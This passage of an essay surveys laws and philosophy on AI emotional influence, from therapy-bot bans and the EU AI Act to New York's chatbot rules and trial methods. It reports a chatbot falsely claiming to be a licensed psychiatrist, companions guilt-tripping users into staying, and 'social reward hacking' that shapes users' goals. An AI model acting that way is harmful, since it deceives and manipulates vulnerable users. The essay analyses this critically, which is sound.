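Tennessee's law targets AI systems that pose as qualified mental health professionals. Nebraska has a similar rule and also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*.

California nearly joined the stricter group. Its bill, SB 903, would have barred companies from offering therapy through a companion chatbot, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk*. The bill passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

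The best-known enforcement has come from states using much older laws. Lopopolo's comparison, from July 2026, mentions no penalties against companies under the Illinois or Nevada bans, but it describes a lawsuit that Pennsylvania brought in May against Character.AI, which hosts chatbots with invented personalities, for practising medicine without a licence. A character called Emilie had told a state investigator posing as a patient that it was a psychiatrist, given a licence number that the state says is invalid, and offered to assess whether medication might help. Texas opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta in August 2025 under its consumer protection law. States may not need new statutes to act against blatant impersonation, at least.

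### Labels, shortages and displaced users

A company can comply with several of these laws by removing the word "therapist" from its app and adding a disclaimer, without changing the model. Amy Kuhn, who sponsored Maine's law, wanted to ensure that chatbots such as ChatGPT couldn't replace therapists, according to the Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used*. But people can use a general-purpose assistant as a therapist even if nobody offers it as one.

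Supporters can reply that calling a chatbot a therapist is itself harmful. Gretchen Rydin, a sponsor of Colorado's law, says in Digital Health Insights that patients mistake chatbots for legitimate therapy, and Cavalera and colleagues want developers to avoid terms such as "AI therapist" because they invite misplaced trust. A law aimed only at conduct would also have to stop every assistant from consoling anyone, which would be absurd. These are good arguments for honest labels, but an honest label doesn't protect a person who knows she is talking to a chatbot if it flatters her anyway.

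The shortage of professionals is a harder problem. Even Senator Steve Padilla's office, in a press release supporting SB 903 (*California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*), says that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. Cavalera and colleagues describe a trial with 104 women with anxiety disorders in conflict zones. Anxiety fell among those who used a chatbot, but it fell further among those who had three hours of psychotherapy a week. The larger drop supports professionals' claim that they do better than chatbots, but few people in a war zone can get three hours of therapy a week.

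Supervised AI could ease the shortage if one clinician could oversee many conversations, which is roughly what Limbic proposes. Vermont's law may allow something like this, depending on how closely a professional must review each service. Illinois and Nevada prohibit it. The shortage is therefore a stronger objection to those two states' laws than to professional oversight in general.

Critics can also point out that the professions have a stake in the outcome. Illinois officials said their law would protect patients and the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). Associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers sponsored SB 903, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The professions may still be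 right, and companies selling chatbots have interests too. But the professions' stake is a reason to ask for evidence that a restriction protects patients, and to be suspicious of one that excludes even treatments that work.

Finally, bans may push users of therapy apps towards general-purpose assistants. Neither the Illinois nor the Nevada act requires anyone to find out where those users go. Patients who already have a therapist also use chatbots. Wysa's *American Psychological Association warns against AI therapy* (2026) reports that in a 2026 survey by the association, 77% of psychologists said patients had used AI for support or a related purpose, and 39% said patients had used it to diagnose themselves. Wysa sells its own chatbot, so it has a reason to publicise such figures. Still, therapists can provide some professional oversight without a new law by asking clients what they have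 been telling ChatGPT.

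## The view that the person must set the emotional goal

People who hold this view would let an AI system change someone's emotions if the person chose the emotional goal and the influence works through the person's own judgment rather than bypassing it. They think who chose the goal matters more than credentials, because a licensed therapist using a well-tested treatment can still push a client towards a state the client never wanted.

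A system can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. A meditation app may explain exactly how it calms people, yet calm everyone who opens it, including those who wanted cheering up. A companion chatbot may serve a goal its user chose, such as feeling less lonely, by acting hurt whenever she tries to log off. Agreeing to use a system is different from setting its goal. The people who tried PAIR all agreed to take part, but PAIR still picked their target states.

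### Who decides what someone feels

*Who Gets to Say How You Feel?* (Kim, 2026) proposes affective sovereignty, the right to remain the final interpreter of one's own emotions. Kim traces the idea to a job candidate whose video interview earned a low "enthusiasm" score from an automated system. She had been nervous, and in her culture restraint is a sign of respect, but she had no way to contest the score.

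Kim also tried to build the right into software. Developers usually train an emotion classifier to minimise its prediction errors. Kim's design adds a penalty for contradicting what users report feeling and another for coercive or deceptive influence on their emotions. When uncertainty is high, or when an action would go against the user's stated preferences, the system's best option is to hold back and ask the user.

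In simulations, this design overrode users' own accounts 14.1% of the time, down from 32.4%, and repeated a mistake after a correction 13.2% of the time, down from 36.4%. It also left about 70% of decisions to the user, which Kim considers a form of respect. But a system that holds back that often has fewer chances to contradict anyone, so the result mainly confirms that the penalty works as Kim designed it. No real users took part, and some might find so many questions maddening.

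In *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap*, Kim (2026) responds to the objection that a good enough system could read people better than they read themselves. The response draws partly on Keito Inoshita's argument that people give different emotional labels to the same expression or passage, and that asking more people measures their disagreement more precisely but doesn't remove it. A model that gives "sadness" a score of 0.94 may therefore have predicted the most common label without identifying what the feeling means to the person who has it. Kim adds that if a system became highly reliable at a narrow task, people could be justified in relying on it, or in letting it give warnings or take limited action, but it would still have no right to the last word.

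A system can also influence how people interpret their feelings without contradicting them. *When Good Design Becomes the Problem* (Kim, 2026) cites a Stanford study in which 36.3% of companion chatbots' messages returned the user's own words in a more polished form. Someone might type three muddled lines about being angry, a bit ashamed and not sure why, and get back a neat sentence about anger. Searching for the right word may itself help people regulate a feeling, so a chatbot that cuts the search short could reduce the benefit. Kim admits that no current measure, including Kim's own, detects this.

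A user can have the final say on how her emotions are interpreted and still not control the goal. A system could accept everything she says about her feelings and still decide that she ought to be calmer. Kim's design lets users record some preferences, but the case for letting them set the goal depends more on how emotions function in people's decisions.

### How changing a feeling changes a decision

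The philosopher Lydia Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A suitably designed AI system can manipulate people's emotions and the behaviour that follows from them.
2. Emotions influence deliberation, in which people check their motives against their own beliefs and desires.
3. So such a system can interfere with people's deliberation.
4. People act autonomously only if they can deliberate in this way.
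5. So such a system can restrict their autonomy.

Farina supports the second step with two rival theories of moral thinking. In one, a moral judgment is an emotion, and people find reasons for it afterwards. In the other, emotions help people act on their values by making those values more vivid. Under either theory, reducing a worker's anger at his employer also changes how the worker decides whether to complain.

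Farina's main example is a recommendation algorithm tasked with increasing screen time. It learns that a certain user stays longer when he is angry and learns which articles anger him, so it shows him more of them. Farina follows another philosopher, Michael Klenk, in holding that carelessness can be enough for manipulation, so nobody at the company has to want the user angry.

Farina does not object to all emotional influence. If a friend has told you that she'd like to run more but hates running alone, you can text her an invitation without manipulating her, because she knows why you sent it. Farina would also accept an app that nudges people away from emotions they can't control, if they would want the nudge.

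These exceptions show that the first step of Farina's argument depends on what counts as manipulation. A system that openly helps someone reach a state she chose also changes her emotions, and therefore her deliberation. Farina's argument counts against that system too unless we can tell manipulation from help.

### One reassuring sentence

Suppose a woman is drafting a complaint against her landlord late at night, and her AI assistant tells her, "You don't have to sort this out tonight." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys several accounts of manipulation, and whether this sentence counts as manipulation depends on which account is used.

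Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses reason. If the deadline is three weeks away, the sentence gives her a good reason to stop, and nothing is wrong if she stops for that reason. But if the sentence works only because the assistant says it in a slow, soft voice while the screen dims, she becomes calm without considering any reason. This account can cover too much, though. Dressing up for a job interview also influences people without giving them much of a reason, and hardly anyone calls that manipulation.

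Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. By this definition, the sentence is not manipulative if she asked for help winding down and understands that the assistant is providing it, but it is if the company secretly favours such sentences because they bring users back the next evening. However, this account misses guilt trips and nagging, which are usually obvious to their victims, as when a chatbot begs her not to leave.

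For Joel Rudinow, manipulation means deceiving people or playing on their weaknesses. The woman is exhausted and hates conflict. If the assistant uses that to get her to drop a valid complaint, it manipulates her even if she sees what is happening, but if it only helps her get to bed, it takes her exhaustion into account without exploiting it. This distinction seems to depend on the assistant's purpose, which may be hard to establish. Klenk's account avoids the problem because influence is manipulative if the influencer doesn't care whether the method gives people good reasons to feel or act differently. By that standard, a company could be manipulating users if it trained its assistant on their ratings and never checked whether the reassurance was warranted.

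To apply any of these accounts, a regulator would need to know more than the sentence itself, including what the woman asked for, what she understood, and what the company rewarded during training. Calling the sentence "manipulation" would not always settle whether it was harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Shlomo Cohen counts some ways of soothing a person's insecurities as manipulation but thinks they are often harmless.

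### Should an assistant calm justified anger?

On Sunday, a man asks his assistant to keep him calm this week because he has been snapping at his children. On Wednesday, he finds that his employer left overtime off his last three payslips, and he tells the assistant he is shaking with rage. Given the emotional goal he explicitly set on Sunday, should the assistant now try to lower his anger?

*The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) distinguishes whether anger is useful from whether it is apt, meaning that it fits what happened. The worker's anger is apt only if his employer wronged him, he knows about the wrong, and he is angry because of it and in proportion to it. If a payroll clerk made an honest mistake, the worker's anger may be excusable but isn't apt. Three short payslips in a row suggest something worse, but the assistant has heard only the worker's side.

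Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. Someone can know that an act is unjust and feel nothing, just as someone can know that a painting is beautiful without being moved by it. She thinks a person who feels nothing at injustice lacks something valuable, even if he always behaves well. Critics such as Martha Nussbaum argue that anger alienates possible allies and aggravates conflict. Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger generally makes things worse, but she denies that this settles whether people should be angry. They may sometimes do better to let their anger go, but they then give up something that matters.

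She is writing mainly about victims of systematic injustice such as racism. She argues that having to choose between fitting anger and their own interests wrongs them further, and she calls this affective injustice. The missing wages are a smaller matter, but one of her everyday examples applies directly. An unfaithful lover says, "you shouldn't get angry because it's just going to make me cheat more". That changes the subject from whether the anger is justified to whether it is convenient. An assistant that responds to missing wages with only a breathing exercise does much the same, and it would be worse if the employer had supplied the assistant as part of a wellbeing scheme.

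The assistant can lower his anger in several ways, some of which respect his judgment more than others. It could encourage reappraisal by suggesting that the employer probably meant no harm, but it has no evidence for that, and if he believed it he might not ask for his money. Slow breathing can calm his body without changing his mind about the employer. When a feeling is intense and the person can control the situation, PAIR's rules start with distraction, which would be a poor choice if he had only a few days to file a claim.

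In a good reply, the assistant would help him become steady enough to act. It would also tell him that the missing pay sounds like a serious wrong, if the facts are as he describes, and ask whether he wants to be calm about this too. His request on Sunday was about his children, and he made it before he knew about the payslips. If he still wants calm, the assistant should help him, because giving up his anger is his choice.

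The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a famous reason to doubt that feeling better is all that counts. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. They would float in a tank, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If he is right, calm is worth less than it feels when it depends on a false belief that the employer paid in full.

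Some of that reluctance may be attachment to the life one already has. People also enjoy hot baths and cheerful songs, which make them feel better without changing anything in their lives, and few people object. The difference may be that a bath mostly lifts a mood, and a mood can't be mistaken because it isn't about anything in particular. Anger at an employer is about something, and persuading the man that he was treated fairly would remove his anger by misleading him. The line isn't sharp, however, since a man who has a soothing enough conversation every evening may never claim his wages.

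This view doesn't account for what a person might miss by getting the emotional state she chose. Someone could understand Nozick's experience machine perfectly and still choose to enter it. The view would seem to permit this because she set the goal herself, even if Nozick was right that she would be missing a great deal.

### When wishes are unclear, conflicting or distorted

One objection is that people often don't know what they want to feel. Kim reasonably replies that having the final say doesn't require being infallible. If an assistant suggests that a user seems more hurt than angry, she can decide whether to accept that. A practical difficulty is harder to avoid, because a person in the middle of a panic attack can't fill in a form about her emotional goals. The system therefore needs a default, and a designer has to choose it. The designer can at least tell users what the default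 is and make it easy to change.

People can also want one thing now and another on reflection. *The Code That Binds Us*, by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, many of them at Google, distinguishes the preferences people reveal through clicks and ratings from the ideal preferences they would have if they were fully informed and had time to think clearly. Revealed preferences are easier to optimise, and companies want a product that people like and adopt. An assistant may therefore learn to give the man whatever soothes him on Wednesday night, whether or not he would be glad of it a month later.

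Manzini and colleagues test relationships between people and assistants against four values that they take from human relationships:

- Benefit: the relationship does the person more good than harm.
- Flourishing: it leaves room to grow into the kind of person she wants to be.
- Autonomy: she acts on motives of her own, without undue pressure from others.
- Care: those with more power, here the developers, attend to her needs, including when they shut a service down.

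Benefit and flourishing can conflict. For example, an assistant that always agrees with someone may cheer her up tonight but make her worse at noticing her own mistakes. Manzini and colleagues don't think everyone must use an assistant for self-improvement, and they warn against assistants that make paternalistic decisions for their users. They acknowledge that their values come from Western philosophy, and that some people may want an AI precisely because it differs from a human companion.

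Serving people's ideal preferences is risky because a company allowed to guess what a user would want on reflection can reinstate its own target and call it hers. It would be safer for the assistant to rely on considered wishes that she has expressed and can revise. Even those wishes don't justify every method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away supports her own decision, but it would still have been better to find an honest way to help.

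The most considered wish isn't always the best informed, either. The man was calmer on Sunday than on Wednesday, but on Sunday he didn't know that his employer was underpaying him. So the assistant has reason to check an old instruction when important facts change, and not to assume that he was right when he was calmer.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, has often treated people's goals as fixed in advance. In a long relationship, however, the system helps to shape both those goals and the user's judgment of whether it is meeting them. Socioaffective alignment means taking this mutual influence into account when deciding whether a system serves its user well.

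Kirk and colleagues call one way this can go wrong "social reward hacking". The system uses social cues to shape what the user wants, getting longer conversations or higher ratings while harming the user's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without anyone intending it. After six months of nightly conversations, a woman might sincerely tell her AI companion that her goal is to feel close to it and no longer need her friends, but the companion may have influenced that goal.

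Friends and spouses change what people want too, so the change alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Kirk and colleagues admit that legitimate changes in preference are hard to separate from undue influence. They suggest systems that help users recognise patterns they wouldn't endorse if they were aware of them. A companion could, for example, show the woman what she asked for in her first week and ask whether she likes how her requests have changed. But the companion may already have influenced the judgment she uses to answer. Kirk and colleagues also offer little evidence of how often such changes happen, since most of the research they draw on observed people for a single session.

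Depression can distort a person's emotional goal even when no chatbot has influenced it. A severely depressed person may ask to feel nothing, or believe that she doesn't deserve to feel better. Letting her set the goal doesn't oblige an assistant to pursue it, just as a friend can believe that she wants to be numb and still refuse to help. Farina's exception for nudges that a person would want may also cover someone who, when she was well, asked others to watch for signs of depression. But a person who has been depressed for years may never have formed such a wish while well. Someone else then has to judge what would be good for her, and a clinician with a duty of care is better placed to do that than a company guessing at her ideal preferences.

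## The view that some kinds of emotional influence should be banned

People who hold this view think some emotional influence should be illegal even if the user agreed to it and chose the goal herself. New York's legislature included this idea in a new chatbot law, which voids any contract clause that waives the law's protections. Supporters of such bans make three arguments, each based on protecting a different group of people.

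The most widely accepted argument is that children are less able than adults to protect themselves. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% confided in it. Parents can't easily step in, because many don't know how often their children use AI. In the survey, 40% of children that age used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but parents put the figure at 26%.

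Some people can't freely refuse a request, even when they are competent to decide for themselves. An employee whose manager wants software to scan her face for signs of boredom can't say no without annoying the person who sets her pay, and a pupil can't leave school to avoid it. Employment law already limits what people may agree to for this reason, so a worker can't give up the right to the minimum wage even if he wants to.

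The remaining argument is that some designs exploit attachment. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a memo by the New York law's sponsor about chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, so that guilt keeps the users talking. Knowing that the sadness is simulated may not protect users much, since developers would otherwise have little reason to build the tactic, although some users may simply enjoy it, as people enjoy sad films. In the French survey, 59% of those who used AI companions felt they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI. Galissaire warns that this isn't evidence of addiction, but it does suggest that design makes a difference.

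The argument from attachment also applies to adults, but it meets the most resistance there, because an adult who has talked to an AI companion for a year may want it to miss her. Legislators have mostly acted to protect children, workers and students.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans several practices, three of which are relevant here. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

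The ban on manipulation covers adults and children alike. To prove a breach, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision.
3. She therefore made a decision she would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

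Distorting her behaviour may be the objective or the effect, so the regulator needn't prove that anyone at the company intended it. The harm is harder to establish. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely man that it will be miserable if he logs off, and he stays another hour. The first three conditions may well hold, but an hour is not a significant harm. The act's preamble allows for harm that builds up over time, though a regulator might need months of his private conversations to prove it.

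A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It applies even without deception, but it has a similar harm test. Loneliness isn't listed, though a lawyer might try to argue that it is a social situation.

The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education is much simpler, because it requires no proof of harm and applies even with consent. It has an exception for medical or safety reasons, which the European Commission interpreted narrowly in its February 2025 guidelines, so an employer can't use it to monitor general stress levels or look for burnout. The guidelines also limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces and voices. A call centre may track its customers' emotions by voice, but not its employees'.

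The ban on emotion inference wouldn't apply if an employer gave staff a wellbeing chatbot that, like PAIR, infers their feelings from what they type. Yet an employer may learn far more from what staff confide in a chatbot than from a bored expression.

According to the act's preamble, the bans on manipulation and exploitation should not affect lawful psychological treatment that meets medical standards, including explicit consent.

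The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), calls the act's safeguards "feeble". Negreiro and Anaç (2026) of the European Parliament's research service noted in May that the EU still had no legal framework specific to AI companions.

### The KIDS Act proposal

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed rules for AI companions and other chatbots, but only to protect minors. Under Article 14 of the KIDS Act, providers would have to avoid features that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) explains why it makes sense to regulate the design and not just the output. A companion might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed her, and promise always to be there. Hardly anyone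 would ban any one of these statements, but hearing them for months could lead her to rely on the chatbot instead of people.

The duty applies to general-purpose chatbots as well as companions. Providers would have to assess risks before release, and all but small firms would have to keep monitoring afterwards. By default, a chatbot couldn't use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except when necessary for safety. Social networks and games couldn't switch an embedded chatbot on automatically or encourage minors to use it.

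A provider would have to predict dependence, and the proposal gives little guidance on how. Roeingh points out that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that it is hard to tell when comfort becomes reliance. A chatbot can also seem like a friend without claiming to be one, because its training rewarded warm and agreeable replies, and Article 14 doesn't expressly cover training.

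The Commission would generally bar children under 13 from holding accounts on the social media it considers risky, but would let them use AI companions under parental controls. Galissaire asks why the two are treated differently, and notes that only 32% of the French parents felt sufficiently supported in helping their children with AI. In a non-binding vote in 2025, the European Parliament voted 483 to 92 for a stricter rule, with a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

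None of this is law yet. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, public feedback closed on 26 November 2026, and the Commission will present a summary to the Parliament and the Council.

### China

China's rules on human-like AI, under which Li Linlin lost her AI boyfriend, took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025 that protected adults as well as children. The draft barred companies from simulating an elderly user's relatives and from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor.

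The Chinese regulator's draft also required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene in extreme cases. New York's legislators, by contrast, want chatbots to probe children's feelings less. A company has to watch users fairly closely to notice that they are becoming dependent, so any law that makes companies responsible for preventing dependence will push them somewhat toward monitoring users' feelings.

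### New York's twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. More than 20 organisations and over 300 mental health practitioners in the state had endorsed it, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not provide to anyone under 18. Seven of them concern emotions or relationships. The chatbot may not:

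- suggest that it is human, alive or capable of feeling emotions
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over her
- present anything as its own opinion, or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what she wrote
- use health or personal information that she shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session
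- encourage her to keep secrets, isolate herself or avoid seeking help

The others cover matters such as sexual content, encouragement of suicide, and any further companionship features the attorney general adds by regulation. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

The list would make a system like PAIR very hard to offer to a 17-year-old. If she typed that she was nervous about an exam, PAIR could respond. But its follow-up questions about her feelings might not be allowed, and it couldn't use the personal details in the note it had written about her the previous evening. The law has no exception for medical treatment, so a generative therapy app that a doctor recommended to a teenager would face the same limits.

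The law also covers general-purpose assistants, because it applies to any generative AI that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation. Customer service bots and research tools are exempt only if they can't talk about anything else.

### California and the other states

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is milder and bans hardly any emotional influence as such. Operators must tell users that a companion chatbot is AI if they might otherwise think it human, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also take measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. But individuals can sue under SB 243, whereas only the attorney general can seek penalties under New York's earlier companion law of 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark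 AI Companion Laws*. In September 2026 California added a law requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that twelve states had by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to refer suicidal users to help. All except New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's also give minors extra protection, generally including reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and dependence.

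Connecticut's law is unusually strict. It bars a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Because a language model can produce almost any sentence, this standard is hard to meet.

Congress is considering similar bills. One in the US Senate (2026) would bar companion chatbots from "creating emotional dependency" in minors, and a Senate committee voted 22 to 0 to advance a bill restricting chatbots for children, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*.

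| | Whom it protects | Emotional influence it restricts | Intent or effect? | General-purpose assistants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (applies since February 2025) | Everyone; workers and students from emotion inference | Harmful manipulation; exploiting vulnerability; reading emotions from faces or voices at work and in education | Either, plus likely significant harm; for emotion inference, neither | Yes |
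| EU KIDS Act (proposed September 2026) | Under-18s | Simulated relationships likely to create dependence; most memory of earlier conversations | Likely effect | Yes |
| China (draft of December 2025; final rules in force July 2026) | Everyone, with extra rules for minors and the elderly | Designing for dependence or psychological control; emotional manipulation | Both | If they simulate a human personality and interact emotionally |
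| New York S9051B (in force January 2027) | Under-18s | Twelve listed features | Mostly neither; the output is enough | Yes |
| California SB 243 (in force January 2026) | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors | Very little; mainly disclosure, breaks and crisis protocols | Neither; it prescribes procedures | Arguably, if they can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
| The other state companion laws (mostly in force from 2027) | Everyone, with extra rules for minors in most states | Usually manipulation and dependence in minors | Usually whether the company took reasonable measures | Most clearly in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which have broad definitions |

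### What courts and regulators have decided

Courts have decided much less than one might expect from the number of lawsuits. Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son Adam's suicide, and OpenAI denies responsibility. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it broke consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the best-known cases, a mother alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into an abusive relationship before he killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

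In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for processing users' data without a valid legal basis and failing to check their ages. The finding concerned data protection rather than emotional harm. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to hand over information about their companion chatbots, but this was an inquiry and accused none of them of wrongdoing.

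Legislators are therefore acting ahead of the courts. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill in the state assembly, argued that lawmakers had to regulate chatbots to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. A verdict could take years, and companies can settle to avoid one. But legislators who act before anyone has established which features cause harm will probably ban some harmless ones.

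### Vague words, age checks and a peanut allergy

Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." Under New York's law, this could be encouragement or illegal flattery. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools, and that its vagueness raises free speech concerns.

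Defenders can reply that courts have long applied vague standards such as "reasonable care", and that New York's attorney general can issue rules to clarify the terms. This reply works fairly well for the KIDS Act, which concerns a product's design and its likely result over time. It works less well for New York's definition, which covers features that produce a banned output "at any point", so a single sentence might be a violation. A company facing $25,000 for each violation has a strong reason to make its chatbot cold. The ban on encouraging secrecy is clear enough to withstand the charge of vagueness, but the bans on flattery and opinions probably aren't.

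Age checks affect adults as well. Companies must treat every user in New York as a child until they have checked that she isn't. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the KIDS Act would work in much the same way. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users and would rather let parents set a flag on a child's device. To protect privacy, New York requires companies to offer more than one way to check age, including one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous, and to delete the data straight afterwards. An adult who refuses the check gets the children's version, which can't, for example, use what she said about her diabetes the day before.

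That kind of forgetting could endanger a child. In another of the Future of Privacy Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a candy bar that contains peanuts. New York's law may bar the chatbot from using the earlier disclosure to warn her. Roeingh raises the same problem with a child who disclosed suicidal thoughts the previous evening. The KIDS Act has a safety exception, and New York could add one to its law with a single sentence.

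The loss of comfort is harder to make up for. A teenager who can't talk to her family could still tell a chatbot that she is miserable and get a response, but it couldn't ask the next day whether things were any better. Whether she would be worse off depends on how much companion chatbots help and how often they create dependence, and the evidence on both is contested.

Companies also complain, with some reason, about having to follow different rules in each state. Brinsa notes that California generally requires "reasonable measures", which gives a company a process it can show it followed, while New York offers no comparable process. A company could follow the strictest rules everywhere, but then New York's legislature would be deciding how chatbots talk to teenagers in Ohio. The variety is mostly a nuisance unless states measure the results, which could help them learn which rules work.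 JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), from Virginia's commission on technology and science, recommends reviewing the impact of chatbot laws after they pass.

### Why stop at eighteen?

A chatbot that acts hurt when its user says goodnight may influence an adult as effectively as a child. Yet apart from China's rules and Article 5 of the EU AI Act, most limits on emotional influence protect only minors. Washington's law is a partial exception because it requires companies to stop chatbots from explicitly telling users of any age that they are human.

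The usual reason for restricting only what minors can use is respect for adults' choices. That is a good reason not to ban AI companions, but a weaker one for allowing tactics that make leaving them painful. Respecting someone's choice to use a companion includes respecting her choice to stop, and messages begging her to stay make that choice harder to act on. Most adults would lose little if such tactics were banned. Phoebe Zhang, for example, could keep both her AI boyfriends, provided they didn't make her feel guilty for going to bed.

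Some adults would object that a good partner should mind when they leave, and they might sincerely ask for an AI companion that sulks. People who think the user should set the emotional goal would have trouble refusing them. Supporters of a ban can answer that months of sulking may have shaped the request, but that wouldn't apply to someone who asks on the first day.

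## Does it relieve depression and anxiety?

All four views depend partly on whether emotional support from AI works. A ban would hurt people far more if the support relieves depression than if it does nothing for them. PAIR's users felt better within minutes, but someone can feel slightly better after every conversation and still be just as depressed a month later. Trials of therapy chatbots follow people for weeks and, unlike the PAIR study, compare them with people who used something else or nothing.

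### How trials measure relief

Most trials use two questionnaires. The PHQ-9 asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety, with totals from 0 to 21. Kuta and colleagues put the smallest change that matters clinically at about 3.3 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.7 on the GAD-7.

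People in these trials rate their own symptoms, and it is hard to hide from them whether they have been talking to a chatbot, the way a drug trial can hide who got the real pill. Someone who likes the chatbot, or thinks she should be improving by now, may give herself a better score.

To compare trials that used different questionnaires, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the spread of scores (the standard deviation). The result is an effect size, usually written d, or g when corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A minus sign means symptoms fell more with the chatbot.

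The effect size depends heavily on what the comparison group receives. Suppose 300 people join a trial with an average PHQ-9 score of 15 and a standard deviation of 5. A third get a chatbot, a third get a diary app with the same daily reminders, and a third go on a waitlist and get the chatbot after the trial ends.

| | Start | After six weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 15 | 10 | −5 |
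| Diary app | 15 | 11 | −4 |
| Waitlist | 15 | 13 | −2 |

The company can truthfully advertise that symptoms fell by a third. The chatbot's advantage is 3 points over the waitlist (d = −0.6) and 1 point over the diary app (d = −0.2).

The waitlist group accounts for the recovery that would have happened anyway, since people often sign up when they feel worst, but not for the effects of reminders, attention or the hope of getting better. People on a waitlist may also put off other ways of helping themselves because they expect to get the chatbot soon, which would make the chatbot look even better. An active control, such as the diary app or a sham chatbot without the therapy, deals with more of these problems.

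A waitlist is sometimes the right comparison. The access argument concerns people who would otherwise have no help, which is close to being on a waitlist. But a study needs an active control to show whether the AI itself does any good.

### Therabot

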